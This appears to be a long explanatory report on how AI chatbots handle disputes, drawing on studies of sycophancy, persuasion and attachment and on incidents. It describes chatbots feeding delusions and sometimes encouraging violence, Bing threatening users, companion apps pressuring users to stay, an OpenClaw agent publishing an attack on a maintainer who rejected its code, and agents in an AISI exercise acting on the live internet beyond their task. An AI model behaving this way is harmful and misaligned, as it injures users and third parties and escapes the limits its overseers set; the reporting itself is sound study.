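Real cases prompted the simulation. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He survived. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and another user, who became convinced of having made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect the chatbot of flattery but still carried on. They also cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. These links and allegations do not establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

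*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. The logs held 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human checkers in 78% of a sample.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sycophancy, although the researchers counted even summarising what the user had said as sycophancy. More importantly, 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot presented itself as conscious or as having feelings. About half of the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that the AI was sentient.

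The researchers manually checked every message that the AI model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. Users expressed thoughts of violence towards others in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged the thoughts in 33.3%, though the paper gives this last figure as 17% elsewhere. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

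The logs show chatbots endorsing and elaborating people's delusions, but they can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so there was no comparison with heavy users who stayed well. Someone already becoming ill may also spend more time with a chatbot and steer it towards the delusion.

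Clinical reports have the same limitation. Moore and colleagues cite a detailed report on a single patient and a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. They also cite psychological models in which uncritical agreement makes a strange idea more likely to develop into a delusion. Sycophantic chatbots therefore plausibly make some delusions worse, but it is still unknown whether they bring on illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

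### Why the same model gives way and digs in

The consultants had the opposite problem, since GPT-4 kept defending its recommendation however hard they pushed. Both tendencies can exist in one model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models about the latitudes of cities and then gave them advice, supposedly from another model. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% when the researchers hid it. It also gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, and more than Bayes' rule would justify. Seeing its earlier answer thus makes a model less likely to change it, while contradiction makes it overreact, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

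Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested when models give way by replaying conversations with 11 commercial models about 760,000 times, with and without a single line of pushback. The effect depended on whether the user asserted the opposite answer or only disputed the model's. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge added only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way more to the mild challenge (21.7 points) than to the opposing opinion (13.1). Across the models, the tendency to give way to one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to the tendency to give way to the other.

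The opposing opinion's effect was also about 40 points larger on questions where the model was already uncertain, giving different answers from one attempt to the next. In the longer disputes that Tang and colleagues staged, emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44.3% of the time, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. The models resisted better on stereotypes than on facts, perhaps because developers specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes.

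Written reasoning can make a model more likely to keep its answer under pressure. When Huang and Zhang planted a correct arithmetic answer with its full working in the conversation, pressure made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon it only 4 to 6 percentage points more often. When they planted the answer alone, the increase was 17 to 32 points. Working that contained an error also made the model more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer, at least when the user disputed it without offering another. This may partly explain what happened to the consultants, since GPT-4 had already written out a case for its recommendation before they challenged it, but that is only a guess.

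It was easiest to tell whether a model was correcting itself or just giving in when it had to redo a calculation. Under most kinds of pushback, Sonnet 4.6 showed new working in 70% to 91% of its replies, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing new working. When it faced a fairly confident opposing opinion and showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Under that kind of pressure, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

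## Does a longer dispute give the AI more influence?

In tests by Tang and colleagues, the AI gave way more often the longer simulated users kept arguing. A long dispute might wear people down too. Some people who expect AI to become superhumanly persuasive advise others to talk to chatbots as little as possible, because arguing with a skilled talker gives them time to influence you.

A long dispute with a powerful AI has been compared to a timeshare sale. A company offers a free holiday worth thousands of dollars to anyone who will first spend a few hours alone with a salesman. Some clever people accept the offer after announcing that they won't buy anything, then buy a timeshare anyway. Such stories show that a long pitch can work on bright people who know what is coming, but not how often it works or whether its length is the reason. The free holiday, a room that is awkward to leave and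 a contract ready to sign may also have influenced the buyers.

One reply is that a salesman remembers the last meeting, while many chatbots used to start every conversation afresh. Another is that the known harms don't require any intent to influence anyone. A chatbot could feed a delusion just by matching the user's mood and playing along with a vague role. That is a good reason not to assume malice, but a long conversation is no safer if the harm is accidental. Critics also point out that people who avoid chatbots lose their benefits. In the earlier example of a hundred disputes, someone who never argued with the AI would avoid the 12 new mistakes but also miss the 28 corrections.

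### What chatbots now remember

The point about memory is out of date. ChatGPT was already an exception when critics raised the point, and the other leading chatbots have since added memory. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026), Anthropic extended Claude's memory to free users in March 2026 and made it easier to import histories from rival chatbots. The Decoder's *Google has launched a user-focused memory function for Gemini* reports that Gemini draws on past chats unless the user turns this off. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new memory system for ChatGPT, designed for years of use by hundreds of millions of people.

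By default, a dispute with a leading chatbot may now begin with information the chatbot has saved from earlier ones. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that users can avoid this by turning memory off or opening a temporary chat, which neither uses nor updates memory.

Memory makes it possible for influence to build up, but that doesn't mean it does. A "longer" dispute can mean more turns in one conversation, more conversations, or a relationship that continues for weeks or years, and the evidence differs for each.

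### More turns

A conversation with an AI persuades people more than a single message does, but that doesn't mean a twenty-turn conversation persuades them more than a seven-turn one. The political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues capped conversations at ten turns and, like most studies, measured attitudes only before and after the conversation.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked how people's views changed during a conversation with an AI. (Moore also led the study of delusional chat logs.) American participants used a platform called PersuasionTrace to rate how far they agreed with a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid. OpenAI's GPT-5 then argued against the side they leaned towards, and they rated the claim again after each of its messages. Some participants instead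 discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The researchers analysed 255 conversations, most of which had either a fixed length of four turns or a limit of ten.

When people in 84 of these conversations were grouped by how their beliefs moved over time, about half had barely moved, with an average final shift of 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the full range. The rest shifted by 0.44 on average. Most of their movement came early, and they then drifted partway back and settled. On this evidence, persuadable people are most at risk in the first few messages, and continuing the conversation may undo some of the change.

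The split into halves shouldn't be taken too literally, because the sorting method will divide any set of people into groups, and Moore and colleagues accept that these two differed mainly in how far people moved overall. Asking for a rating after every message may also have encouraged participants to stick to their earlier answers. The disputes lasted only four turns, so the results don't rule out that people tire and give in after an hour.

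*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied longer conversations and found that people and models both changed their positions less often as the conversation went on, with a steeper decline for people. From turn 21 onwards, both mostly kept their positions. If the most persuadable people had already stopped talking by then, the later figures would overstate how stubborn everyone was. Still, neither study found the steady build-up of influence that the timeshare comparison would predict.

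What happens during a conversation may matter more than how long it lasts. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) had an AI try to persuade each participant alongside a second AI. Participants became more accepting at the moment the second AI appeared to give in, and their attitudes changed less when it held out. They changed most when the second AI gave in and the conversation had also begun with an icebreaker. A salesman could use a similar tactic by having a friend pose as a buyer.

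### Which tactics move people

PersuasionTrace also offers a clue about the tactics GPT-4 used on the consultants. Moore and colleagues had another AI model rate GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. In 32 conversations, people changed their views less when GPT-5 relied more on authority, such as by citing a doctor. The result was barely statistically significant, but the researchers found the same pattern in 750 debates from an earlier study. Appeals to logic and emotion weren't clearly linked to how much people's views changed in either dataset. In a separate analysis, however, people whose views changed a lot had received more emotional appeals than those whose views barely changed.

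These are correlations, and the AI may have appealed to authority because the person was already resisting. But they are a reason to doubt that an AI necessarily becomes more persuasive as it adds more kinds of appeal during a dispute.

The same project suggests that studying very long disputes by having an AI play the person could mislead researchers. Simply repeating that the claim was true or false swayed ordinary AI models in that role more than GPT-5's actual arguments did. A simulation that used such models would probably exaggerate how much persistence can sway people.

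### More attempts

The best evidence on repeated persuasion comes from the quiz study by Liu and colleagues, in which the human persuaders had a cash incentive. In the first of its two experiments, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. The questions included trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those who chatted knew their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

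When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

| Persuader | Correct when working alone (%) | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer (%) | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer (%) |
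|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did, and also misled them more. Because it argued for each side about half the time, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Its two figures average about 69%, close to the 70% that people managed alone.

Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human persuader. Its success then fell by about one point per question, while the human persuaders' success didn't change. At that rate, Claude's lead would be about four points by the tenth question. DeepSeek started about seven points ahead of the humans and lost about 0.8 points per question.

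The models lost influence mainly when they argued for wrong answers. Claude's success with these fell by 1.6 points per question, and DeepSeek's by 1.3. When they argued for right answers, the declines were under half a point and could have been due to chance. People also followed Claude less often after a question on which it had argued for the wrong answer while they stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. The rate dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

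Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount an AI that had proved unreliable. Another possibility is that they tired of its style, since a separate AI model counted many more repetitive phrases in the models' messages than in the humans'. These analyses were exploratory, but the difference between right and wrong answers fits the first explanation better, because a tiresome style should have made the models less persuasive about equally on both.

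This protection depends on people noticing the AI's mistakes. In the quiz, the AI argued for a wrong answer about half the time, on questions where many people knew the right one. Someone who had received good advice from a chatbot for a year would have little reason to distrust it, and might be unable to judge the one answer that was misleading. The results are therefore much less reassuring about an AI that is nearly always right than about one that is often wrong.

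### Returning to the same dispute

Each quiz question was also on a new subject, so the experiment didn't test ten attempts to change the same belief. A better test would bring people back to argue about the same topic. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each debated climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. Each debate lasted ten turns. On-screen cards encouraged participants to ask for details, offer counter-arguments or question the model's certainty. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject.

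Carrillo and colleagues have released the data so that others can study how opinions change from week to week. But only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final dataset. If those who found the debates annoying or unconvincing were more likely to drop out, the remaining participants would look more persuadable than people in general.

Until someone reports such results, the way opinions fade gives a rough idea of how far they could build up. In the 2025 political experiments, about 40% of the effect was left after a month. Suppose an AI argues the same point once a month, and each conversation adds 10 points to whatever remains. The total after each conversation would be:

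- first month: 10
- second month: 0.4 × 10 + 10 = 14
- third month: 0.4 × 14 + 10 = 15.6

The effect would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7 points, which is two-thirds more than the effect of a single conversation. The ceiling would be higher if the conversations were weekly, because less would fade in between, and lower if people became harder to persuade each time. It could also be higher if part of the effect fades more slowly than the calculation assumes. Under that assumption, only about 1% of the effect would remain five months after a single conversation, but in the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found about 15% (1.9 of 12.9 points) left after five to ten months.

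Repeated conversations don't seem to make people better at judging claims for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, participants talked to an AI in three sessions over four weeks but gained no lasting skill at spotting misinformation. Someone who relies on a chatbot to check the news may therefore have to keep relying on it.

### A continuing relationship

A salesman who has become a friend has another advantage, because refusing him is unpleasant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, that tested whether people become attached to an AI. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal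 activity of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and tried to befriend the user. Half of the participants talked about personal matters and half about British policy. The AI remembered previous conversations with half of all participants.

Participants grew more attached to the AI over time. Each week, they rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Ratings were about six points higher with a warm AI than with a cold one. They rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with the warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group that had talked to it only once, but the researchers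 had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

Meanwhile, people came to enjoy the warm AI less. They rated it 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth. They also felt less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They estimate that, compared with the cold AI, the warm AI produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for mental health or social life.

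Repeated contact also changed some views, even without a dispute. After four weeks, people who talked with a warm AI scored about five points higher on a scale of belief that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief. The warm versions spoke as if they had emotions and experiences, and participants' beliefs about AI in general moved in that direction.

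It is unclear whether attachment makes people easier to persuade about anything else. In the policy conversations, Kirk and colleagues had the AI argue for one side and asked participants to rate their support before and after. Each week, they also had participants discuss with the AI a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They are keeping the results of these weekly persuasion tasks for a separate paper. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports that hidden arguments, made after four weeks of building trust, shifted views by only 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

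Participants could easily tell whether the AI remembered them, but memory made little difference to their attachment, perhaps partly because a warm AI seemed to know people even when it had no record of them. Memory also had no effect on most other outcomes, though it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious. The memory features in today's chatbots may therefore matter less than their manner. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and that a typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

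Warmth may also make an AI less likely to disagree with a person in the first place. In tests without participants, the researchers measured sycophancy at 36.9% in the coldest version tested and 88.6% in the warmest. So an AI that behaves like a close friend may be more likely to confirm a person's mistake than to argue them out of a correct belief.

### Where the sales pitch comparison holds

The comparison with a timeshare sale is most convincing when someone can make a binding decision before the conversation ends. The salesman needs the buyer to agree only once, even if the buyer's opinion of timeshares soon stops improving. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaging only 4.9 turns got many more people to sign.

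A longer dispute can be more dangerous even if the AI's arguments don't get any stronger, because the AI has more chances to ask. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot asks a buyer to put down a deposit, and each request has a 5% chance of success. The chance that the buyer agrees within ten requests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This probably overstates the risk, since someone who has refused nine times is likely to have a less than 5% chance of agreeing to the tenth request. But a buyer can still end up paying without their low opinion of the offer ever changing.

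People can leave a chat more easily than a salesman's office, but some products respond to a goodbye with pressure to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested such replies in a chatbot that imitated popular companion apps. In one reply, the AI begged the user to stay, saying it existed only for them. In others, it said it had one more thing to tell them or pretended to grab their arm. Someone who has grown attached to the AI over several weeks would presumably find these replies harder to ignore.

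## Can a dispute with an AI turn hostile or lead it to retaliate?

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened people, in at least two cases after they had questioned what it said.

### Bing and the year 2022

Microsoft's Bing chatbot combined web search with OpenAI's GPT-4. Shortly after its launch, a user asked it when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. In a screenshot that Fortune (2023) describes, Bing replied that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. It correctly gave the day's date as 12 February 2023, but said that this came before 16 December 2022. When the user contradicted it, Bing answered "You have been a bad user. I have been a good Bing," according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Republic World (2023) reports that it also told the user to apologise.

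The Post could not verify the screenshots, but a reporter for the Associated Press had a similar experience. According to the agency's story, which NBC DFW carried, the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. Its replies grew more hostile when the reporter asked it to explain itself. It compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

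Bing could not carry out its threats. It could search the web and talk, but it could not do things like send emails, which users were still asking Microsoft to allow.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the intended tone. It gave two likely reasons: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the messages it received.

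Both reasons fit how the system worked. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that for each reply, the model received the user's latest message along with the recent conversation, some search results and Microsoft's instructions. Angry messages from either the user or the model therefore remained in the text that the model was continuing. In the human writing that models learn from, people often answer an insult with another one.

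Microsoft also said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it, but that doesn't fit the reported cases very well. One user had only asked when a film was showing, and the reporter had asked for an explanation. Perhaps the chatbot was matching its own earlier replies as much as the user's. Once it had defended a mistake, that defence was part of the conversation too. Kumaran and colleagues later found that models are less likely to change an earlier answer when it is visible to them.

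Microsoft's main remedy was to keep conversations short. It first allowed five turns per session and 50 per day, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. It soon raised the session limit to six and added a counter so people could see when they would have to start again. It also let users choose between a more precise and a more creative style, and changed some behaviours that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial".

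A limit on turns discards the conversation, including any hostile messages, before it gets very long. It does not change the model's tendency to answer hostility with hostility, and it interrupts long, useful conversations. Microsoft made several changes within a few weeks, so it is hard to say how much the limit contributed.

### ChatGPT in a car park quarrel

People also match each other's tone. The linguists Jonathan Culpeper and Vittorio Tantucci call this the reciprocity of politeness and impoliteness, and compare it to a balance of payments, in which a polite request creates a credit and an insult creates a debt. People usually respond to the request by agreeing politely, and to the insult with another insult. They can choose not to respond in kind, but others notice because they expect it.

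Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, tested whether ChatGPT 4.0 follows the same pattern. They used transcripts of five real arguments over parking from YouTube videos. At each point in an argument, they gave ChatGPT everything said so far and asked for the most plausible response by one speaker to another. They then compared its suggestions with what the people had said next.

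They scored each turn for impoliteness by counting features of the wording:

score = 2 × insulting constructions + insulting words + 1 if it addresses "you" + an adjustment for length

"You stupid idiot" scores 2 for the construction, 2 for the two insulting words and 1 for "you", which makes 5 before the adjustment for length.

ChatGPT was more polite than the people, whose turns scored about half a point higher for impoliteness on average, mainly because they swore more. But it matched the impoliteness of the turn it was answering about as closely as the people did. It also used more implied insults such as sarcasm, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of theirs. When one man threatened to smash another's glasses into his face, ChatGPT suggested the reply "Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" The man who was threatened had sworn at him instead.

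The scoring leaves out implied insults, so it may make ChatGPT look gentler than it was. Tantucci and Culpeper think sarcasm dampened the conflict, and replies did tend to be less impolite after it. But they also cite Culpeper's earlier work, in which people judged unconventional insults to be more impolite than conventional ones.

ChatGPT's turns became ruder as the arguments went on. Its later suggestions included "you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to scratch someone's car with a key. In one case it was ruder than the real speaker, a woman who had joined an argument by saying "Excuse me" and asking a man to move. ChatGPT had her tell him to get a grip.

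The size of the increase is uncertain. Tantucci and Culpeper estimate it at 0.08 points per turn, which they say is about one point every 15 turns. Their uncertainty range is 0.1 to 0.14, which doesn't include the estimate, so the 0.1 is probably a misprint. If it should be 0.01, a one-point increase could take anywhere from 7 to 100 turns.

The increase may also have a simpler cause, with ChatGPT just matching the rudeness of the last few messages. The researchers argue that the memory of a hostile conversation gradually overrides the model's training to be polite. But by their description, ChatGPT was responding to what the people had said, and people tend to get ruder as this kind of argument goes on, so matching alone would produce the same increase. To find out whether an AI escalates a quarrel by itself, researchers would have to let it answer someone whose rudeness stayed the same.

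The more important limit is that ChatGPT was voicing a party to someone else's quarrel. If someone asks what an angry driver would plausibly say next, a rude line is a good answer. At some points, ChatGPT even checked that the material was for academic research and would not cause harm. Its replies don't show that it would threaten the person it was talking to. *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, Lancaster University's press statement about the study, greatly overstates the findings when it says that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge".

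The study shows that a model that is polite by default will write threats when they fit the role and the conversation. This matters little in a linguistics experiment, but more when someone gives a model a combative role and lets it post on the internet.

### When the user is angry

A chatbot seems to respond differently to rudeness than to a request to play someone in an argument. Tantucci and Culpeper cite an experiment by Quan and Chen (2025) in which ChatGPT 4.0 received deliberately impolite prompts. It engaged less than it did with polite prompts, but it was not clearly rude. A buyer who swears at a chatbot might therefore get a less detailed answer about the car, but probably not an insult.

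Newer models seem more inclined to placate an angry user. Alnasser and colleagues found that they apologised more when objections were strongly worded, and emotional appeals worked best in the disputes staged by Tang and colleagues. Both results suggest that a person who gets upset with a current chatbot is more likely to get an apology or false agreement than retaliation, though neither shows how a chatbot would respond to an hour of abuse.

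The evidence on users' own anger is indirect. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research on anger and counter-argument, but most of the evidence concerns conflicts with other people, which a chatbot can make worse while staying friendly. Chatbots did this when they took people's side in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, and when they encouraged violent thoughts in some of the delusional chat logs. A quarrel in which the AI takes the user's side may be more dangerous than a quarrel with the AI, because another person could be hurt.

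### Models that can end the conversation

Anthropic's approach to abusive conversations differed from Microsoft's limit on turns. In August 2025, the company's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced that these two models could close a chat in its consumer apps.

The models may end a conversation when a user asks them to. Otherwise, they may do so only as a last resort, in extreme cases where a user persists with abuse or harmful requests, several attempts to redirect them have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic instructs the models not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, since that person may need it most.

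Disagreement alone isn't grounds for Claude to end a chat, even on very controversial subjects, and Anthropic expects that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature. If a buyer tells Claude ten times that its estimate is nonsense, Claude should reply each time, and the rules don't allow it to end the chat because it is losing the argument.

The consequences for the user are mild. They can't send another message in that conversation, but they can start a new one immediately, and their other chats are unaffected. They can also edit an earlier message to create a new branch of the old conversation. Editing a message from before the hostile exchange removes that exchange from the model's input, much as Bing's limit on turns did.

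Anthropic introduced the feature mainly for the model's sake. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether its interests matter for their own sake, but wants to take easy precautions in case it does. Anthropic tested Opus 4's preferences before releasing it and reported a consistent aversion to harmful tasks, a "pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations when it could do so in simulations. These observations of what the model wrote and did don't establish that it felt anything.

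Protecting users was therefore not the main aim, although Anthropic says the feature has broader relevance to safety. It may still help users, because a model that can end a conversation has an option besides giving in or answering abuse with abuse. Anthropic described the feature as an experiment and gave no figures on whether it makes conversations less hostile.

### The agent and the volunteer

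A chatbot's insults can do limited damage while they stay in a chat window, but an AI agent, which can act as well as talk, can take a dispute further. In February 2026, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code.

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program with about 130 million downloads a month. He described the dispute in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Matplotlib's volunteers had been struggling with many poor AI-written contributions, so the project required that each submission of new code involve a human who understood it. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer, give it a personality and leave it to work with little supervision.

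The agent submitted a change that was supposed to make matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the request, citing the rule about human involvement. He gives another reason in his second post. The project had set this task aside for beginners, and he had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change himself. The purpose was to teach a newcomer who might become a regular volunteer, which an AI agent would not. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting, whoever submitted it.

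Rathbun replied on the project's page with a link to a blog post it had published, and added "Judge the code, not the coder." In the post, which was about 1,100 words long and named Shambaugh in its title, the agent accused him of rejecting the code out of prejudice and insecurity, because he feared that AI would make him worthless. The agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him online. Shambaugh says that it also presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back" and that research can be used as a weapon.

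Shambaugh calmly told the agent that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request. He said he would extend it grace and hoped it would do the same. He wrote this mainly for other agents that might read the page later. An apology appeared within about a day. According to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), it began "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". Rathbun then kept submitting code to other projects.

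The attack didn't get the code accepted, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh roughly estimates that a quarter of the comments he happened to see sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post without reading his account or the original discussion. This is consistent with the evidence on persuasion, since few readers would check an accusation against the project's records.

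The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that included quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written. It later admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations and retracted the article. Shambaugh had already worried that an employer might one day ask a chatbot about him and get the agent's version of events.

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. In his third post, he explains that he knew how such agents worked, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet and had time to publish a reply the same day. He also knew that he was dealing with an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger would turn up at his door.

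### What the operator said

The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and Shambaugh's fourth post reproduces much of what the operator said. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. As a result, nobody outside the project knows which model wrote the attack.

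By this account, the operator gave the agent very little guidance. They had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog often about its work. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the bad reaction. They kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

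The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, known in OpenClaw as a soul document. It described the agent as important and a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, to push back when necessary, not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. The file contained nothing about attacking people and no sign of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safeguards.

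A file like this gives the model a character to play, as the prompts about the parking disputes did. An indignant blog post is a plausible response to rejection from a proud programmer who never stands down, and the internet has plenty of examples to imitate. Some people dismissed the hype around OpenClaw by saying that its agents are only computers playing characters. Shambaugh replies that a burglar is still in your house even if he is only trying out the lifestyle. He is right that the harm is real either way, but the character matters for prevention, because rewriting the file might have been enough to avoid the attack.

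### How much of it was the agent's own doing?

Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instructions or approval. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator ordered it or saw it happening and approved, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

He has good evidence that a program did the writing. Rathbun's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The research and the long posts came faster than a person could have produced them by hand. The posts also read like typical AI writing, while the operator's messages had spelling mistakes and a different voice.

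Showing that nobody told the program to do it is much harder. A short message from the operator would have left the same pattern of activity, and Shambaugh had no record of the messages between the operator and the program. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote on his blog that it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but that it would also be very easy to prompt one to do it. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part. Their statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", although the context suggests that they left out a "not".

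Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The agent published a version of its soul document that matched the operator's except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could have controlled both copies. The agent said the advice to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, but in the same comment it seemed to say it had deployed itself. Shambaugh also takes the fact that the attack stayed online after the apology as a sign that the operator was absent, but The Register reported within days that the post was gone and that it was unclear who had removed it.

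The agent could edit its own soul document, so it is unclear who wrote each part. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and championing free speech had appeared. Some of the file has human spelling mistakes, and some of it reads like AI writing. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several of the lines, the agent changed or added others, and the operator then supervised it only loosely. If so, the agent may have made its own character more combative, though a person had chosen the starting point.

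Shambaugh's main conclusion seems reasonable, since the attack probably didn't need a specific order. But calling the attack autonomous can hide how much the operator contributed. The operator gave the agent a blog, told it to answer critics without asking first, and didn't read what it published. The AI Incident Database sensibly keeps "allegedly" in the title of *Incident 1373* (2026).

Shambaugh thinks that how autonomous the agent was matters less than people suppose. If the operator ordered the attack, anyone can now harass strangers with little effort or risk of being caught, but if the agent did it unprompted, software can respond to an obstacle by attacking the person responsible. Either would be bad for the next target, though the remedies differ. Holding operators to account would deter a malicious one but might not stop an agent whose operator had forgotten about it.

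The case is also unusual. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, told The Register that those who submit bug reports almost always argue back when he questions them. He thinks most are humans forwarding AI output. He could not recall any reply that included a personal attack.

### An incident with better records

In a more serious incident later in 2026, it was much clearer who gave the orders. During a cybersecurity exercise in July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed something wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released in August, says that agents in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task and targeted real people and organisations. Some involved social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into doing something they should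 refuse to do.

In the worst case, the agent tried to manipulate a maintainer of an open-source project into approving harmful code. The maintainer refused. AISI shut down the exercise within about an hour of discovering the problem and has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so these figures don't imply a one-in-five chance of misbehaviour.

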